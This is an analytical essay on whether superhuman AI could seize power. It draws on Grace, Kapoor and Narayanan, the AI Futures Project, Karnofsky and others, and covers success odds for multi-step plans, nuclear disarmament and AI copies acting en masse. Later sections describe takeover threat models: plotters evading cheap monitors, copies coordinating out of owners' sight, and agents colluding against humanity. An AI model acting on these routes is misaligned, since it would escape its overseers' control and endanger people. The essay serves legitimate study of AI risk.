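Grace questions whether a cleverer planner could act on its discoveries. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and Grace knows of no reason why a difference in intelligence should eventually outweigh differences in all of these. If Charlotte is cleverer than David but David controls more to begin with, people who make the usual argument assume that Charlotte will overtake him, and they rarely explain why.

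People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, according to estimates Grace cites. That is a useful gain but far from domination. As with the Swedish conscripts, data on people may be a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range. Grace answers that the human range is already wide. The best and worst chess players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, which corresponds to an expected score of 100,000 to 1. If ability mattered as much in the rest of life, the cleverest people should already be far more powerful than they are. The comparison is suggestive, though chess ratings reflect years of practice at one game as well as general ability.

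Her deeper objection is that humanity's power comes largely from people building on each other's work. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what millions of other people discovered and built. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A system somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to outdo 100,000 people working together.

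An AI system can read much of what humanity has written, and Grace guesses that it would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. But it can use society's power only as far as society lets it. It may own nothing and have no vote, and its earnings would go to its owners. People may also avoid relying on a system whose aims they can't verify. She thinks a persuasive system might get around these barriers by convincing people to hand over power.

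### Whether slow institutions protect anyone

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, though they call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They complain that people tend to take seriously either AI's potential or the obstacles to using it, but rarely both.

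Kapoor and colleagues use the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They ask which parts of the process could safely become faster, a question that many people who notice the delay don't pursue. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

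This view casts doubt on whether a planner seeking power could act nearly as fast as it can think, and so on whether it could finish before others respond. Its proponents' preferred defence is resilience, which is society's ability to absorb attacks and recover from them. An attacker has much less to gain from attacking a country whose hospitals and power stations can run without their computers.

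AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is the most direct reply, and it addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption wherever mistakes are dangerous. They cited a sepsis detection tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most careful institutions. In one survey, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for a hospital to approve it.

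The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks its main predictions require quick adoption of AI only by the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies could use AI to build better AI, then use that to influence the officials who were slowing everything else down. The group also sees no reason why the speed of learning should be limited to near the human level. Developers spent two decades teaching cars to drive themselves, but a teenager learns in months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would need far less experience on the road.

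Doctors' use of ChatGPT is good evidence that AI advice spreads quickly, but weaker evidence about anything that needs new buildings or machinery, where AI Futures Project itself sees more barriers. Slow institutions can also hurt the defender, for example when they delay software patches.

The two sides also disagree about defence. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend audits, monitoring and other ordinary safeguards. AI Futures Project borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and everyone else. In the joke, a good password stops everyone except Mossad, which nothing can stop. The group concludes that it is safer not to build a system that would try to attack. That is sensible if such a system is possible, but the joke depends on Mossad being unbeatable, and real intelligence services do fail.

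### The arithmetic of chained plans

A bid for power would take many steps, and its chance of success depends heavily on whether the planner can recover from a failure. As with long cyberattacks, the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of the separate steps. The table shows this for a ten-step plan, and its last column allows one retry at every step.

| Chance that each step works | All ten work, with no retries | All ten work, with one retry each |
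|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 95% | 60% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

Raising the chance of success at each step of a ten-step plan from 90% to 99% makes the whole plan 2.6 times as likely to succeed. This is the strongest argument for expecting a modest advantage in skill to produce a large difference in power. A planner with 90% steps gets the same improvement if it can retry each failed step once without penalty, because both attempts fail only 1% of the time.

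The same multiplication helps the defender, who can ruin a plan without understanding it. If each of a plan's ten steps works 99% of the time, the plan has a 90% chance of success. A routine inspection that cuts one step's chance to 50% lowers the plan's chance to 46%. A defender who notices a failed attempt can also prevent retries. Kraus suggests using cheap AI models to read the memories and messages of more powerful ones. Such monitors need to catch only one step of a plot, though a clever plotter will look for steps they can't see.

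This assumes that the steps fail independently. If they all depend on one thing, such as whether the planner has understood a government correctly, they may succeed or fail together. Ten steps that each have a 90% chance of success could then all succeed up to 90% of the time. If the steps would each work alone but interfere with one another, the plan could succeed less than 35% of the time.

An attacker who needs only one way in benefits from a different sum. With m independent openings, each of which works with probability q, the chance that at least one works is

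> 1 − (1 − q)^m

If a network has 100 openings and each works only 2% of the time, the attacker gets in about 87% of the time. This is why network defenders are often at a disadvantage. But someone who wants to dominate a country may have to defeat ten such organisations at about the same time, including the army, the police and the power companies. With the same odds against each, the chance of defeating all ten is about 24%.

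A planner could raise that to about 90% by finding 230 openings in each organisation instead of 100. If openings are as common as software flaws, 230 is not unreasonable. If each organisation has only a few, and some work only once, the plan probably fails. So evidence that a planner can break into any single target does not show that it can take all of them at once.

### Disarming a nuclear state

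Nuclear retaliation is the hardest case for the claim that better strategy leads to domination. A state that can still fire a few missiles after losing a war can destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain. An attacker who wants to remove that threat by force has to destroy nearly every weapon before anyone launches it.

Suppose a state has 5 missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on land. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently, it has only a 35% chance of destroying all 105. To raise that to 90%, it needs a 99.9% chance against each, which still leaves a 10% risk of retaliation. One surviving American missile submarine could carry about 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

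Finding the submarines takes equipment as well as thought. If a quiet submarine may be anywhere in 5 million square kilometres of ocean and a sensor can detect it from 10 kilometres away, covering the area takes about 16,000 sensors with no overlap. A planner might work out how to detect submarines from farther away or predict where they go, but somebody would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea without the other navy noticing.

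Mobile launchers can move while a missile is on its way. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its starting point after half an hour. If each warhead destroys launchers within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 44 warheads to cover that circle. The number would be lower if roads and terrain limited where the launcher could go, or if the missile received updates in flight. Decoys would raise it. Iran kept launching missiles through weeks of American strikes in 2026.

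A planner would therefore look for one weakness that affected many weapons at once, such as a way into the network that carries launch orders. This would replace 105 separate steps with a few. The flaws that AI found in cryptography in 2026 make such an attack harder to dismiss, although outsiders cannot tell which networks they affect. But states prepare for a loss of communications. Each British prime minister writes sealed orders telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, so a planner who cut off London's communications could still face retaliation.

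Analysts disagree about how far AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. In *Foreign Affairs* in August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that AI was unlikely to end it, because an attacker would need extraordinary confidence in a first strike and its opponents could adapt. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that strong enough AI would "presumably be able to upend nuclear deterrence". They may have different levels of AI capability in mind. Known methods of finding and hiding weapons are a fair guide to what a moderately superhuman planner could do, but they reveal little about a system with new physics or new weapons.

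Mowshowitz was discussing *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project if it seems close to giving that rival dominance. If they are right, other states may respond before the planner exists. Mowshowitz adds that countries might even go to war, because it could be too late to act if they wait.

Deterrence works best against a state, which has cities to lose. An AI system acting on its own might have copies in many countries, including the victim's, so there might be no obvious target for retaliation. It would still have something to lose as long as it depended on power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war would destroy. It might also gain influence slowly, without giving any government a reason to fire.

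### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AI systems could win without any superior strategy because there could be so many of them. He supposes that people build systems with roughly human abilities and that these systems then cooperate against humanity, setting aside why they would want to.

Training an advanced model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky similarly estimates several hundred million copies, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces. The copies could earn money to pay for more computers, and hire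 or persuade people to do physical work.

This is one of the routes that skips a premise, since the copies need not find anything a capable human staff would miss. It also changes what Hoel, Lee and Grace have to show. Hoel's Conquer the World has a lone player, whereas the AI here would have a population of copies. The 100,000 people of the Manhattan Project would equal less than a thousandth of that population, although the copies would still need reactors and uranium. Grace accepts that the total amount of machine thought matters. She thinks AI systems that together amounted to slightly more than one von Neumann probably could not take over, but that systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could.

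The figure of 300 million is the hardware's capacity, and the owners decide how to use it. Most copies would be writing software or answering customers under some supervision. To act together, they would have to share an aim, recognise one another and communicate without the owners noticing. This may be easier for copies of one model than for strangers, but the copies would also share its blind spots, like the Go programs that all fell for the same trap.

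People would have large numbers of AI systems too. Kraus thinks billions of capable agents could exist before anyone builds a full superintelligence, and that many might help to stop a rival from taking over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep any of them on humanity's side, so the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus answers that control need not be perfect to prevent a conspiracy on that scale. The defenders would have the advantage in numbers that Karnofsky describes if they can rely on most of the agents, but otherwise the agents they supplied may join the other side.

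Such a contest could also begin without an attack. One of Hoel's readers expects people to hand more and more decisions to AI because it decides well, until they are as helpless without it as they would now be without electricity. If the systems then turned out to have aims of their own, the reader wrote, people would be the ones in the no-win position of the Kobayashi Maru.
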